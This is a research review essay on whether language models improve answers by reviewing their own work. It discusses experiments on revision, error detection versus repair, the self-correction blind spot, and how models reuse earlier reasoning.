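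In IMDb-Rating, participants read 908 film reviews and guessed each one's rating from 1 to 10. In MalAlgoQA, they saw 709 mathematics questions, each with a selected answer that could be wrong, and chose which of four rationales led to that answer. The third task, TISER, has 250 questions about the order of events. The human participants were crowdworkers with at least a high-school education, usually four or five per question.

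The table gives the results before and after revision. The IMDb-Rating column gives mean squared error, so lower is better. The other two columns give accuracy.

| Participant | IMDb-Rating (error) | MalAlgoQA | TISER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large (July 2024) | 1.764 → 1.855 | 75.0% → 74.3% | 45.6% → 46.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.011 → 2.242 | 77.6% → 77.5% | 49.2% → 48.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.594 → 2.058 | 82.9% → 81.5% | 53.6% → 54.8% |
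| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 1.760 → 2.021 | 80.1% → 78.7% | 52.8% → 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.786 → 1.937 | 94.8% → 95.3% | 53.6% → 52.0% |
| People, on average | 2.431 → 1.997 | 83.0% → 88.0% | 38.2% → 40.0% |

People improved on all three tasks. Every model got worse at guessing ratings, and on the other two tasks the models barely moved.

A second answer can differ from the first by chance, so Tao and colleagues also had each model answer again without seeing its first answer, and repeated the comparison ten times. On IMDb-Rating, all five models did significantly worse with the first answer in view than without it. On MalAlgoQA, four models showed no significant difference, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly worse. On TISER, Claude scored 54.8% with its first answer in view and 53.0% without it. This gain is significant even after correction for 15 tests (p = 0.0018), although the paper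 says revision never produced a significant gain. The test concerns variation between runs on the same 250 questions, so it doesn't show that the gain would carry over to new ones.

The prompt's wording limits what we can conclude about reflection from these results. The models were told that the earlier answer came from "another annotator", even when it was their own, and were asked to agree or disagree, which encourages changes. When Tao and colleagues instead asked the model to revise a rating only if it found a specific error, it made far fewer revisions and lost less accuracy, though it still lost some.

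The required format also put the new answer before its one- or two-sentence explanation. A model that writes from left to right has already written the answer by the time it explains it, so the explanation can't improve that answer. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, can work through the question before it fills in the format. For the other models in the table, the experiment tests answering again with a draft in view rather than writing a diagnosis and then revising.

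#### Detection without improvement

On MalAlgoQA, the models changed wrong answers about 3 to 21 times as often as right ones. If a change counts as flagging an error, the models were clearly detecting errors. On IMDb-Rating the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.6, so whether they changed a rating had little to do with whether it was wrong.

The break-even rule explains how the models could detect errors on MalAlgoQA without improving. Changing a right answer always makes it wrong, but changing a wrong answer may just produce another wrong one. If one in three changes to wrong answers succeeds, as with a random choice among the other three options, a model with 80% accuracy must change wrong answers more than 12 times as often as right ones to improve. At 95% accuracy, the ratio must exceed 57. Ratios between 3 and 21 therefore show real signal, but often too little to improve models that were already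 mostly right.

To study repair on its own, Tao and colleagues told each model whether its first answer was right, without revealing the correct option. DeepSeek-R1 then fixed 41.3% of its wrong answers, Claude 37.2%, GPT-4o 33.4%, Mistral 17.1% and Llama 16.8%. Random guessing among the other three options would fix 33.3%. Mistral and Llama did much worse than that, so they must have repeated their answers or favored the remaining wrong options. On questions they had already got wrong, they may have rated a plausible wrong option above the right one.

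Telling models whether their answers were correct raised every model's accuracy more than revising unaided did, by 1.1 points for DeepSeek-R1 and up to 7.4 for GPT-4o. Much of the gain came from keeping correct answers, which the models did 97% to 99.9% of the time. Accurate feedback can therefore help even a model that is poor at fixing errors, by identifying which answers to leave alone.

Results from models and people revising each other's answers support the same conclusion. People rarely made an answer worse on balance, whoever had written it. Models tended to change others' answers toward what they would have written themselves, which helped when the original writer was weaker than the model and hurt when the writer was as good or better. Tao and colleagues take this as evidence that the problem is in revision rather than in the quality of the first answers.

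An appendix reports the same MalAlgoQA test on two OpenAI models from the second half of 2025. Over five runs, accuracy after revision fell from 96.78% to 96.36% for GPT-5-mini and from 84.21% to 83.14% for GPT-5.2, or by about three and eight questions out of 709. These results show no sign that revision helped the newer models, but the appendix has no ratings task, no oracle and no comparison of revisions to right and wrong answers. GPT-5-mini also had little room to improve. At 96.78% accuracy, it would have had to correct 30% of its errors to make up for changing 1% of its right answers to wrong ones. Neither model is among the strongest of late 2026.

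### Can re-reading add information?

Tao and colleagues explain their findings with a general argument, which would apply to later models as well if it were sound:

1. A revision is effective only if it reduces uncertainty about the correct answer.
2. In intrinsic self-correction, the model produces its second answer from the task and its first answer, with nothing new from outside.
3. The first answer came from the same model working on the same task, so it adds no information about the correct answer.
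4. Without new information, revision can't reduce the uncertainty. It can only generate another answer.

The last step is usually supported by a theorem called the data processing inequality. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) explains that if you use some data to predict a quantity, no processing of the data can increase its predictive power in principle. Processing can make a calculation practical or reduce the effect of noise, but it can't create information "out of thin air".

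The premises about where the answers come from are sound. Random sampling adds variation to the second answer, but that variation is unrelated to the truth. The problem is that the theorem uses "uncertainty" in Claude Shannon's sense, which doesn't account for the computation needed to find an answer. The question of how many even divisors 252 has already determines the answer, 12, so by Shannon's measure no uncertainty remains once someone has read the question. By that measure, neither a reflection nor a teacher who says "12" adds any information about the answer. The argument therefore can't explain why an answer key would help and self-review would not.

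In this case, the model lacks the result of a computation, which more computation can supply. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with encrypted messages. For someone with unlimited computing power, an intercepted message contains everything that the original does, but anyone else can predict far more from the decrypted text. The paper defines a measure of usable information that depends on what the observer can compute, and shows that processing can increase it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of mathematicians, who derive new knowledge from axioms without outside information.

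*Data Checklist* (2024) describes the same effect more conservatively, as processing that makes existing information easier to use without creating new information, so it doesn't violate the data processing inequality. The two descriptions disagree about what to call information. On either one, a model that lists divisors in its first answer and tests each of them in its review can end up closer to the truth. If the argument that processing creates no new information ruled this out, it would also rule out any benefit from working step by step before answering.

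The quantity that Tao and colleagues measured does not test the theorem either. They define the information gain of a revision as mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, which can never be negative. What they estimate is a difference between two cross-entropies. For a question with one correct answer, this reduces to:

gain = log₂(probability of the correct answer after revision) − log₂(probability before)

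If a model gives the correct answer in half its runs before revision and in 80% afterward, the gain is 0.68 bits. If its success rate falls to 40%, the gain is −0.32 bits. Mutual information can't be negative, so the negative results on IMDb-Rating, which use a similar formula based on squared error, can't be mutual information. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate restates the change in accuracy or error on a common scale and isn't independent evidence. The lack of improvement it measures doesn't show that the models were unable to improve.

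Tao and colleagues call the argument a falsifiable prediction, and some results go against it. People in their study improved under the same procedure. Some revised other people's answers, which can bring in outside information. But if those who revised their own answers also improved, the argument fails for people, and its premises don't distinguish people from models. Gemma is a clearer counterexample, because its accuracy on trivia rose from 75.5% to 79.2% with no outside information. Kumaran and colleagues had it choose the most probable token at every step, so the gain did not come from random sampling. They suggest that Gemma could recognize some answers as wrong after failing to recall the right ones, much as people can.

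The argument is stronger when the needed information is unavailable to the model. A film review doesn't fully determine the rating its writer gave, and rereading it can't recover what the writer left out. Reflection also can't recover an obscure fact that the model never learned. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* considers a checker that flags wrong identifications of rare substances without supplying a reference value. The model has almost no chance of finding the right identity by trying again, so the checker can catch more errors without improving accuracy.

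## Whether a second look corrects wrong answers

Early reports of self-correction described large gains. RCI, a 2023 method in which a model criticizes its answer and then improves it, raised accuracy by about 7% on grade-school word problems and about 15% on commonsense questions. In October 2023, Huang and colleagues reproduced such gains, but when they removed the rule that stopped revision once an answer was correct, revision lowered accuracy.

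This rule keeps accuracy from falling, because the model never gets to change a right answer. The table shows the percentage of right answers before review, and after up to two rounds of review with and without the rule.

| Model and test | First answer | Review, stopping at the correct answer | Review without correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, word problems | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, commonsense | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
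| GPT-3.5, multi-step factual questions | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, word problems | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, commonsense | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, multi-step factual questions | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

GPT-3.5's gain is largest on the commonsense questions, but guessing would account for most of it. Each question has five options, and the rule gave the model up to two more tries at each question it got wrong. Picking at random among the untried options would correct half of these wrong answers, and GPT-3.5 corrected 57%.

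Without the rule, GPT-3.5 lost 34 points on the same questions. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look relevant, so a request to review the answer pushes the model toward one of them. GPT-4-Turbo lost much less, going from 91.5% to 91.0% on word problems with the least harmful of three review prompts, a difference of one question in 200. Llama 2 fell from 62.0% to 36.5% with another of those prompts. Even in 2023, the damage depended heavily on the model and the wording of the prompt.

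Huang and colleagues found two more ways to overstate the benefit. One is to start with a weak prompt. On a writing task with required content, reviewing with Self-Refine's prompts raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%, but the review prompt described the task more fully than the first prompt did. With full instructions from the start, the model scored 81.8% in a single call, and reviewing its work lowered this to 75.1%. The other is to compare methods that use different numbers of responses. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated their answers to word problems scored 83.0% using nine responses in total, while a majority vote among nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

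In their 2024 survey, Kamoi and colleagues turned such objections into standards for a fair test. They call a setup unrealistic if it uses information that no real user would have, and unfair if the first answer is weaker than the model could have given with the same information. By these standards, they found no reliable evidence that prompting a model for feedback on its own work improves its answers in general. They did find success when reliable external feedback was available, when developers had fine-tuned a model for correction on a large amount of data, and when the task was unusually easy to check, for instance because an answer splits into parts that the model can verify one by one. Because the survey mainly reports a lack of evidence in work up to 2024, it doesn't rule out that a later model could do better.

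### Finding a mistake and fixing it

Huang and colleagues blamed the failures on models' poor judgment of whether an answer is correct. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) examined this in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* by testing models on finding mistakes separately from fixing them. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words or tracking shuffled objects, and marked the first mistake in each.

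GPT-4, the best of five models, identified the step with the mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, in 52.9% of cases. PaLM 2 itself reached at most 24.7%. People without special training agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were, so the puzzles weren't ambiguous. When asked about each step separately, models also reported mistakes in more of the solutions that had none. Tyen and colleagues think this is because each extra question is another chance to report a mistake.

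In the repair test, a program cut off PaLM 2's solution just before the marked mistake. The model then rewrote that step, with up to eight tries to produce a version different from the original, and finished the solution. Depending on the puzzle, this corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers and made 0% to 11% of the right ones wrong. Restarting from a random step corrected only 5% to 22% of the wrong answers and made 7% to 16% of the right ones wrong.

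Knowing the location therefore made a large difference, but the paper's title suggests more success than its results show. On every puzzle, more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong. PaLM 2 was also never given a diagnosis of its mistake, so the experiment shows the value of trying again from the right place but provides little evidence on whether a model can act on written criticism. Tyen and colleagues also calculate that on the shuffled-objects puzzle the procedure would raise an accuracy of 50% to 68.6% but lower an accuracy of 99% to 92.8%, as the break-even rule implies.

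A model may fix fewer of its errors when it is given its own guess about where they are. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) had three older models locate the error in their own wrong solutions to word problems, then gave them that location as a hint. GPT-3.5 fixed 26.8% of its errors without the hint and 15.5% with it. Claude 3 Haiku, from 2024, dropped from 29.1% to 12.8%. Li concludes that hints hurt all three models, but the third, DeepSeek-Chat, fixed five of 30 errors without the hint and eight with it.

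Li also found that Claude 3 Haiku recognized 10.1% of its errors and GPT-3.5 recognized 81.5%, although they fixed similar shares. Li inferred that detection and repair are largely independent abilities. The experiment can't establish this, because it included only wrong solutions and so didn't measure how often the models flag correct ones. Li's main result, that the most accurate model was the worst at fixing its errors, is also weakly supported. That model, DeepSeek-Chat, fixed five of 30 errors, and the confidence interval for its rate, 6% to 35%, includes the rates of the other two models.

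### Doubtful answers and hard questions

In the tests so far, a review could help simply because it gave the model another attempt. Li, Yang and Ettinger (2024) isolated the effect of the written reflections in *When Hindsight is Not 20/20*. They had GPT-3.5 answer each question four times independently, write a critique of each answer, and then give a final answer based on all four answers and critiques. In the control condition, the model saw only the four answers before giving its final one.

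On TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, the critiques raised a score for similarity to the reference answers from 60.7 to 72.8. On HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts, they lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 76.2%, according to a manual check of 1,000 questions.

To explain the losses, Li and colleagues sorted the HotpotQA questions by human ratings of difficulty and by how many of the first answers were right. They then repeated the test with ten answers per question. To get enough wrong answers at every level of difficulty, they included some answers to slightly altered versions of the questions. Reflection helped when the share of right answers was below about 20% for easy questions, 30% for medium ones and 50% for hard ones, and hurt when it was above.

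Some of this pattern is unavoidable, since when every first answer is right, a change can only do harm. But Li and colleagues also noticed that the model usually went with the majority of its first answers when it had no critiques, and did so less often when it had them. Following the majority less often helps when the majority is wrong and hurts when it is right, whether or not the critiques are any good.

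Li and colleagues advise using reflection when a model's first answers are unreliable, especially on hard questions. But users rarely know how reliable those answers are, and GPT-4 did poorly in one attempt to have it estimate this. Li and colleagues suggest instead checking whether the model's repeated answers agree. If they do, reflection probably won't help much. This test fails when a model keeps making the same mistake.

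The effect of revision also depends on the type of task. Zhang had 29 open-weight models revise their answers unaided, and accuracy fell in 39 of 82 combinations of model and test. It fell in 20 of 28 combinations on yes-or-no reading questions, but in only 10 of 28 on word problems and 9 of 26 on causal inference.

A revision that corrects nothing can be redundant, leave an error in place, or introduce a new one. OLMo-3.1-32B, one of these models, from late 2025, gave second answers to 3,270 reading questions. Its answer was right both times in 2,767 cases and wrong both times in 367. It changed from right to wrong in 40 cases and from wrong to right in 96.

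Stronger review instructions tend to make models change more answers, including right ones. When Zhang gave 11 models five review instructions on the reading questions, all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral instruction lowered it least, and more forceful requests to switch broke more additional answers than they fixed. By contrast, OLMo-3-7B, a small model from late 2025, had 533 right answers to 1,319 word problems before its review and the same 533 afterward. It explicitly kept 869 answers, and Zhang's program treated another 432 unclear verdicts as decisions to keep. An unchanged score can therefore come partly from how the program handles unclear verdicts.

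### Eight models write trick questions

Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, recorded which rule each failed attempt broke as well as accuracy, because accuracy alone can't show whether a model fixed the fault it had been told about or succeeded by chance on another attempt. They tested eight models released between late 2024 and spring 2025: GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, DeepSeek's reasoning model, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick.

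The models had to write items for the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

Each session went as follows:

1. The model produced four items. In half of the sessions it had to invent them, and in the other half it had to supply existing trick questions that weren't part of the test.
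2. Three language models graded every item. A valid item needed a tempting wrong answer, a single right answer, clear wording and simple mathematics, and it could not copy a published test item. One failing mark from any grader was enough to reject it.
3. The model explained why its rejected items had failed and wrote advice for itself in three forms: an explanation, keywords and step-by-step instructions.
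4. It replaced the rejected items, once with each form of advice and once with no advice at all.

The table gives the results over 64 sessions, averaged over the four kinds of retry. The last column follows from the other two.

| Task | Valid at first | Valid after the retry | Share of failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing items | 17.2% | 28.1% | 13% |
| Supplying existing questions | 28.9% | 60.2% | 44% |
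| Both | 23.0% | 44.1% | 27% |

The overall score nearly doubled, but it could not have fallen, since only rejected items got another try. The graders also told the models which items to replace, so this was not intrinsic self-correction. It is more informative to compare the repair rate with the success rate of first attempts. When inventing items, the models repaired 13% of their failures, while 17% of their first attempts had succeeded. They seem to have gained nothing beyond another attempt, although the failures may have come disproportionately from the weaker models and harder prompts. When supplying existing questions, they succeeded on 44% of retries, compared with 29% of first attempts, but they may simply have replaced one famous puzzle with another.

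Retrying without advice is the best check on whether the reflections themselves helped. It did about as well as retrying with keywords or with instructions. Retrying with explanations did best, recovering roughly one more item, but its advantage was not statistically significant in six of the eight models.

#### The same fault again

When a retry failed, it broke the same rule as before in 484 of 567 cases (85.4%). Some repetition would occur by chance, because two failures often match if most failures are of a few kinds. Weatherhead and colleagues estimated the chance rate at 74.7% by shuffling the kinds of failure among retries with the same task and the same form of advice. The models therefore repeated their failures about 11 percentage points more often than chance would predict.

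This excess is statistically clear but much less striking than the 85.4%. Differences between the models could also explain it, because the shuffle mixed all eight together. If one model tends to copy and another tends to write unclear items, each will repeat its usual fault more often than the mixture predicts. The result is therefore good evidence that the reflections did not remove these habits, but weaker evidence that the models ignored the particular fault they had just described.

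In one session, for example, o4-mini considered a puzzle about the exponential growth of lily pads, which is one of the test's standard items. In its reasoning, it noted the rule against copying but concluded that the puzzle was widely shared and not part of the test. After the rejection, it justified the puzzle in the same way and resubmitted it. Weatherhead and colleagues point out that models can list the standard items when asked, so o4-mini could probably have applied the rule, but it never checked the puzzle against those items.

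The five reasoning models had no advantage over the other three. The size of the gap is uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. Its text reports average gains of 3.6 points for the reasoning models and 11.1 for the others, but its results for individual models average 21.6 points for both groups.

All the pass rates depend on the automated graders, which agreed only moderately with people (0.54, where 1 is perfect). People initially agreed with each other about as much (0.55), which suggests that the rules were less clear-cut than the paper implies by calling them auditable.

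### Repair when the fault is known

A model can fail to correct an answer even when someone else has found the error. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, cite a 2025 study, *Feedback Friction*, in which models kept giving wrong answers despite targeted critiques from a writer with access to the correct answers. Near-ideal feedback is therefore not always enough, but the result doesn't show whether the fault lay with the critiques or with the models that received them.

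Jiang and colleagues removed this ambiguity by having a program write the feedback. They gave 19 models writing tasks with strict rules, such as writing an exact number of words and including certain phrases, putting particular words in particular positions, or writing a fixed number of sentences without certain words. After each draft, the program listed every remaining violation. If the text was the wrong length, the program gave the current count, the target, and how many words to add or remove. The model could revise up to eight times.

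GPT-5.6 Sol, from 2026, met all the rules in 99.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%. The average over all 19 models was 55.5%, and the weakest, Qwen3 1.7B, reached 17.4%. These figures include drafts that were right at the first attempt, so they don't measure repair alone. To isolate repair, Jiang and colleagues had pairs of small models revise identical drafts to an exact length. Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, scored 42 to 77 points higher than the models it was compared with, although all received the same kind of exact feedback.

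Models often failed for reasons that had little to do with understanding the complaint. Qwen3 30B-A3B typically kept the same word count when the program asked for anything from 10 fewer words to 20 more. Failing models also tended to repeat an earlier draft word for word, and rarely recovered afterward. Deleting the earlier conversation helped some of them stop repeating themselves, but did not reliably lead to a correct text.

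With exact feedback, the two best models almost completely solved these tasks. They may not repair a flawed proof as easily, because knowing that a proof fails at step four is much less help in fixing it than knowing that a text is six words too long.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that model strength made a similar difference when models corrected their answers using a tool's reports. The tool tested whether the web links in an answer worked, so that the model could replace the dead ones. GPT-5-nano, from 2025, used the tool but kept proposing links that it had already flagged, and 48 invented links persisted through as many as 14 rounds. In GPT-5-nano's final answers, 7.5% of links were dead, compared with 0.6% for GPT-5.1.

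### Unaided review on newer models

The finding that models get worse when they review their own reasoning no longer holds generally, because several recent models improve when they review work that is easy to check. The evidence still fits the weaker claim that a model's unaided review does not dependably correct its answers, and the strongest models tested have gained little from it.

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favorable results. The study tested models from 2025 and early 2026 on several tasks, including SAT puzzles, which require setting variables to true or false so that every condition in a formula holds. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one takes only a pass through the conditions. The table shows the percentage of right answers before and after review for SAT puzzles and for BBEH, a set of difficult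 reasoning questions.

| Model | SAT | BBEH, open answers | BBEH, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large (December 2025) | 34.6 → 65.0 | 17.0 → 25.7 | 27.8 → 26.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.0 → 34.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 39.0 → 42.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 42.0 → 47.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 97.0 → 100 | 80.9 → 82.3 | 84.0 → 85.1 |

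On SAT, Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed 42 of its 57 wrong answers without changing any right answers to wrong ones. When it reviewed its answers to 200 expert-level multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, accuracy rose from 11.0% to 13.5%, but the model changed 17 of its 22 right answers to wrong ones and 22 wrong answers to right ones. This looks more like answering the questions again than correcting errors.

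Within BBEH, too, the gains were larger on question types that were easier to verify, with a correlation of 0.65 across 23 types. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rated how easy each type was to verify. Review lowered average accuracy by 4.3 points on movie recommendations, which the two models rated among the hardest to verify.

These gains may overstate what reflection adds. For the open BBEH questions, the first prompt told the model to act as "a precise short-answer engine" and give an exact word or number, while the critique prompt invited it to examine the logic. A model that hadn't worked through the problem the first time would benefit from doing so, even if it never looked at its earlier answer. On SAT, only the review prompt told the model to check each condition. Stav and colleagues also didn't compare review with using the same computation to generate independent answers and take a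 vote. In a 2023 comparison of that kind, debate did worse than voting.

Some apparent corrections don't change the answer. A scoring program looks for the final answer in a model's text and marks it wrong if the text breaks off too early or uses the wrong format. During a review, the model can restate the same answer in a form the program can read. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, separated this effect from real changes by counting corrections only where the program could read the answers before and after review.

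The tests covered Qwen3.5 models with up to 9 billion parameters, Gemma 4 12B, and two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. In five tests of the two larger models, review raised the score by as much as 27.5 points, but the net contribution from changed answers was zero in all five. These tests were small, so they could have missed a modest effect. In the smallest Qwen3.5 models, review did change the substance of answers, often for the worse.

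Chen and colleagues also showed that the same artifact can make review look harmful. Review appeared to lower accuracy when the prompts often caused the revised text to break off early. After they fixed the prompts, review appeared to raise accuracy for the same models and tasks. Older results in either direction may contain some of this error unless the researchers tracked unreadable answers.

Reasoning models check so much before they answer that they leave less for a requested review to find. Lee and colleagues counted an average of 19.1 checks of intermediate steps per reasoning trace in one such model. Stav and colleagues give two possible reasons for Gemini's small gains, this earlier checking and the fact that a model with 97% accuracy has few errors left to fix. Nobody appears to have published a test of unaided review on GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4, so it is unknown whether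 the strongest models of late 2026 gain anything from it.

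## Why models approve their own work in stock phrases

When a model approves its own work with a stock phrase such as "no contradictions, continue," the favorable verdict and the repetitive wording need separate explanations, because either can occur without the other. A model can approve its work in an original, detailed sentence, and some of the models in Self-Refine criticized replies in terms as generic as any approval.

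Researchers have proposed several explanations both for why models approve their own work and for why they do so in stock phrases. They have tested most of these explanations without asking a model to reflect on its work, for example by planting an error in a half-finished solution. Fan Huang's pilot used a single checklist, so it can't show which explanation accounts for Qwen's 90 stock approvals.

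### The same error in two places

A model that misses an error may lack the knowledge to recognize it, or may have the knowledge and not use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these cases by putting the same error either in the model's own turn, which the model then continued, or in the user's message, which the model then answered. In Tsui's illustration, the question is what 1 + 1 equals, and the planted answer is 3. The model stopped without comment when the 3 was in its own turn, but explained that the answer was 2 when the user had written the 3.

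Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot, and defines it for a given error as:

blind spot = 1 − P(right answer | error in the model's turn) / P(right answer | error in the user's message)

A model that reaches the right answer after 80% of errors in the user's turn, but after only 28% of the same errors in its own turn, has a blind spot of 65%. A value of zero means the model does equally well wherever the error appears.

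The test used 286 trivial questions, 1,313 word problems into which GPT-4.1 had inserted a reasoning error, and 448 solutions containing real mistakes by language models. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open-weight models without reasoning training, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B (both 2024). It was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024) and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 (2025).

These models often left errors they could fix, but not necessarily because they regarded the text as their own. As Tsui acknowledges, the two versions differ in the position of the turn as well as in whose turn it is. A model is expected to reply to a user's message, but it can simply stop after an answer that already looks complete. The models also weren't asked to review anything. In ReFlect, the model likewise wrote its checklist in the same stream as the work, but the headings did prompt it to consider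 consistency and assumptions.

A separate critique call resembles the version with the user's message, because the draft arrives in the prompt. If the blind spot were the main reason for stock approvals, a separate call should remove most of them. But Self-Refine used separate calls, and ChatGPT still approved roughly three quarters of its wrong programs.

#### The effect of "Wait"

Tsui also added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's turn, which reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The accuracy of Qwen3-14B, a 2025 model tested with its reasoning mode off, rose from 11.7% to 86.8%. "But" and "However" helped less.

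One word can't teach a model arithmetic, so the models must already have been able to make these corrections. "Wait" probably works by making a doubt or a recalculation a likely continuation, whereas a heading such as "Consistency check" can easily be followed by "no contradictions". The models also wrote words like "Wait" unprompted more often when the error was the user's, by 179.5% on the word problems and 73.6% on the genuine mistakes.

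But every test item contained an error, so the results don't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right answer, as more forceful review instructions did in Zhang's tests. Adding it to every answer could raise the false-alarm rate along with the detection rate.

Tsui looked for the effect inside Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. He recorded their activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, at the last token of each error, and averaged the difference between the two versions. Subtracting this average difference while a model processed an error in its own turn made it correct more errors, including errors from test sets not used to compute the average. Adding "Wait" also led to more corrections, but it hardly moved the activations in this direction. So the models seem to lack a cue to re-evaluate, in addition to treating text in their own turn differently.

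The 64.5% figure applies to planted errors and doesn't estimate how often models overlook their own. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and moved them into a user's message, where the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. The models therefore had the knowledge to catch at least that share. They may have been unable to recognize the rest wherever those errors appeared.

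### Planted errors that models correct

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, give a more favorable account of how models handle errors in their own turn. Seven models each wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. Llama 3.1 405B then altered the text, such as by moving a decimal point or replacing multiplication with division, and the original model finished the solution as if it had written the altered part. In a second condition, the altered text came from a different model. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers on grade-school word problems.

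| Model | No planted error | Error in the model's own text | Error in another model's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 8.8 |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7 | 9.3 | 9.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 16.3 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 24.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 87.0 |

All seven models date from 2024 or January 2025, and only QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models. In one problem, a worker earns 1.2 times her normal rate for overtime, and the planted error changed this to 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B calculated an overtime rate of $15, then noted that the problem gave 1.2 and corrected the rate to $12.

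Silver and colleagues concluded that models may correct themselves more often than earlier work suggested, though they also found that models commonly miss simple planted errors. This doesn't contradict Tsui, because a blind spot of 64.5% still leaves a model correcting about a third as many errors in its own turn as in a user's message. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (September 2026) reports a similar rate. It describes altering one step in solutions that had led to right answers, then forcing the model to continue. The model corrected the error in 27% of the continuations. In others it reached the right answer without mentioning the error, so the absence of a written correction doesn't prove that the error had any effect.

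Without being asked to review their work, the two models in Huang's pilot, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, reached the right answer on more than 40% of the word problems with planted errors. When Huang asked them to fill in a checklist, they changed one answer in 120 runs. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the first result makes it unlikely that these models approved their work because they can't notice errors in their own turn.

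The last two columns of the table also help separate the effect of who wrote the text from the effect of where it appears. In both conditions, the error was in the model's own turn, and for six of the seven models it mattered little who had written the text around it. This fits Tsui's decision to describe his result in terms of the model's role in the conversation rather than authorship. The exception, QwQ, did much worse with another model's text. Silver and colleagues found that it began its usual self-checking only when the text was in a style like its own.

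Planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones. Something in the context led the model to write its own mistakes, whereas a planted error, such as a changed operator, may clash with the text around it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) also found that some models can distinguish their own output from text a researcher has inserted in their turn. Such a model might correct an inserted error more readily than one of its own.

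### Reusing earlier reasoning

Even when a model reviews its work on request, it may rely on what it wrote before instead of returning to the evidence. Fan, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Recompute or Reuse?* with 16 models that take both images and text, from InternVL2-8B (2024) to Qwen3.6-27B (2026). They used 800 pairs of similar images with different answers to the same question. The model first reasoned about one image. It then received the other image, together with its earlier reasoning and a standard opening for a reflection. The analysis included only pairs in which the model answered correctly for each image on its own, so it could always have given the right answer by looking at the new image.

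Many models did not reach the right answer for the new image. The share of reflections that did ranged from 22.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B in its reasoning mode to 88.0% for Gemma 4 31B. With no image, the models gave the old answer in 53.3% to 97.2% of cases, which shows that the earlier text was enough to produce it.

Fan and colleagues then removed parts of the earlier reasoning to see which mattered. Deleting the observations, quantities and deductions raised the share of right answers by 43.8 percentage points compared with deleting the same amount of other text. Deleting the stated final answer had little effect on which answer the models preferred. The models were therefore reusing the evidence behind their answer more than they were sticking to the answer itself. In the divisor example, a model would treat 21 as an established entry on the list and get 13 again when it recounted.

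The old reasoning also still influenced models somewhat after they had given the right answer. When Fan and colleagues removed the supporting evidence from a correct response and let the model continue, it returned to the old answer in 69.0% of cases. Models that had never seen the old reasoning gave that answer in 7.2% of cases under the same treatment.

Asking the models to look at the image again produced no reliable improvement. Fan and colleagues had more success when they changed the computation so that the new answer could not draw on the old reasoning. Across five Qwen models, the share of right answers rose from 35.3% to 53.6%, and the share that repeated the old answer fell from 39.2% to 3.7%. That fall was almost twice as large as the rise in right answers, so many of the reflections ended in an answer that was neither the old one nor the right one.

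Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing requested reflection, and it supports the idea that earlier text steers a review. But it covers a special case where the evidence has changed and the old reasoning no longer applies. In an ordinary review the task stays the same, and reusing a sound deduction saves effort without doing harm. Reuse also contributes less to approvals of wrong work when a model's mistakes rarely lie in its premises, because a model that reuses sound premises can still catch a bad final step.

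### Do models favor their own work?

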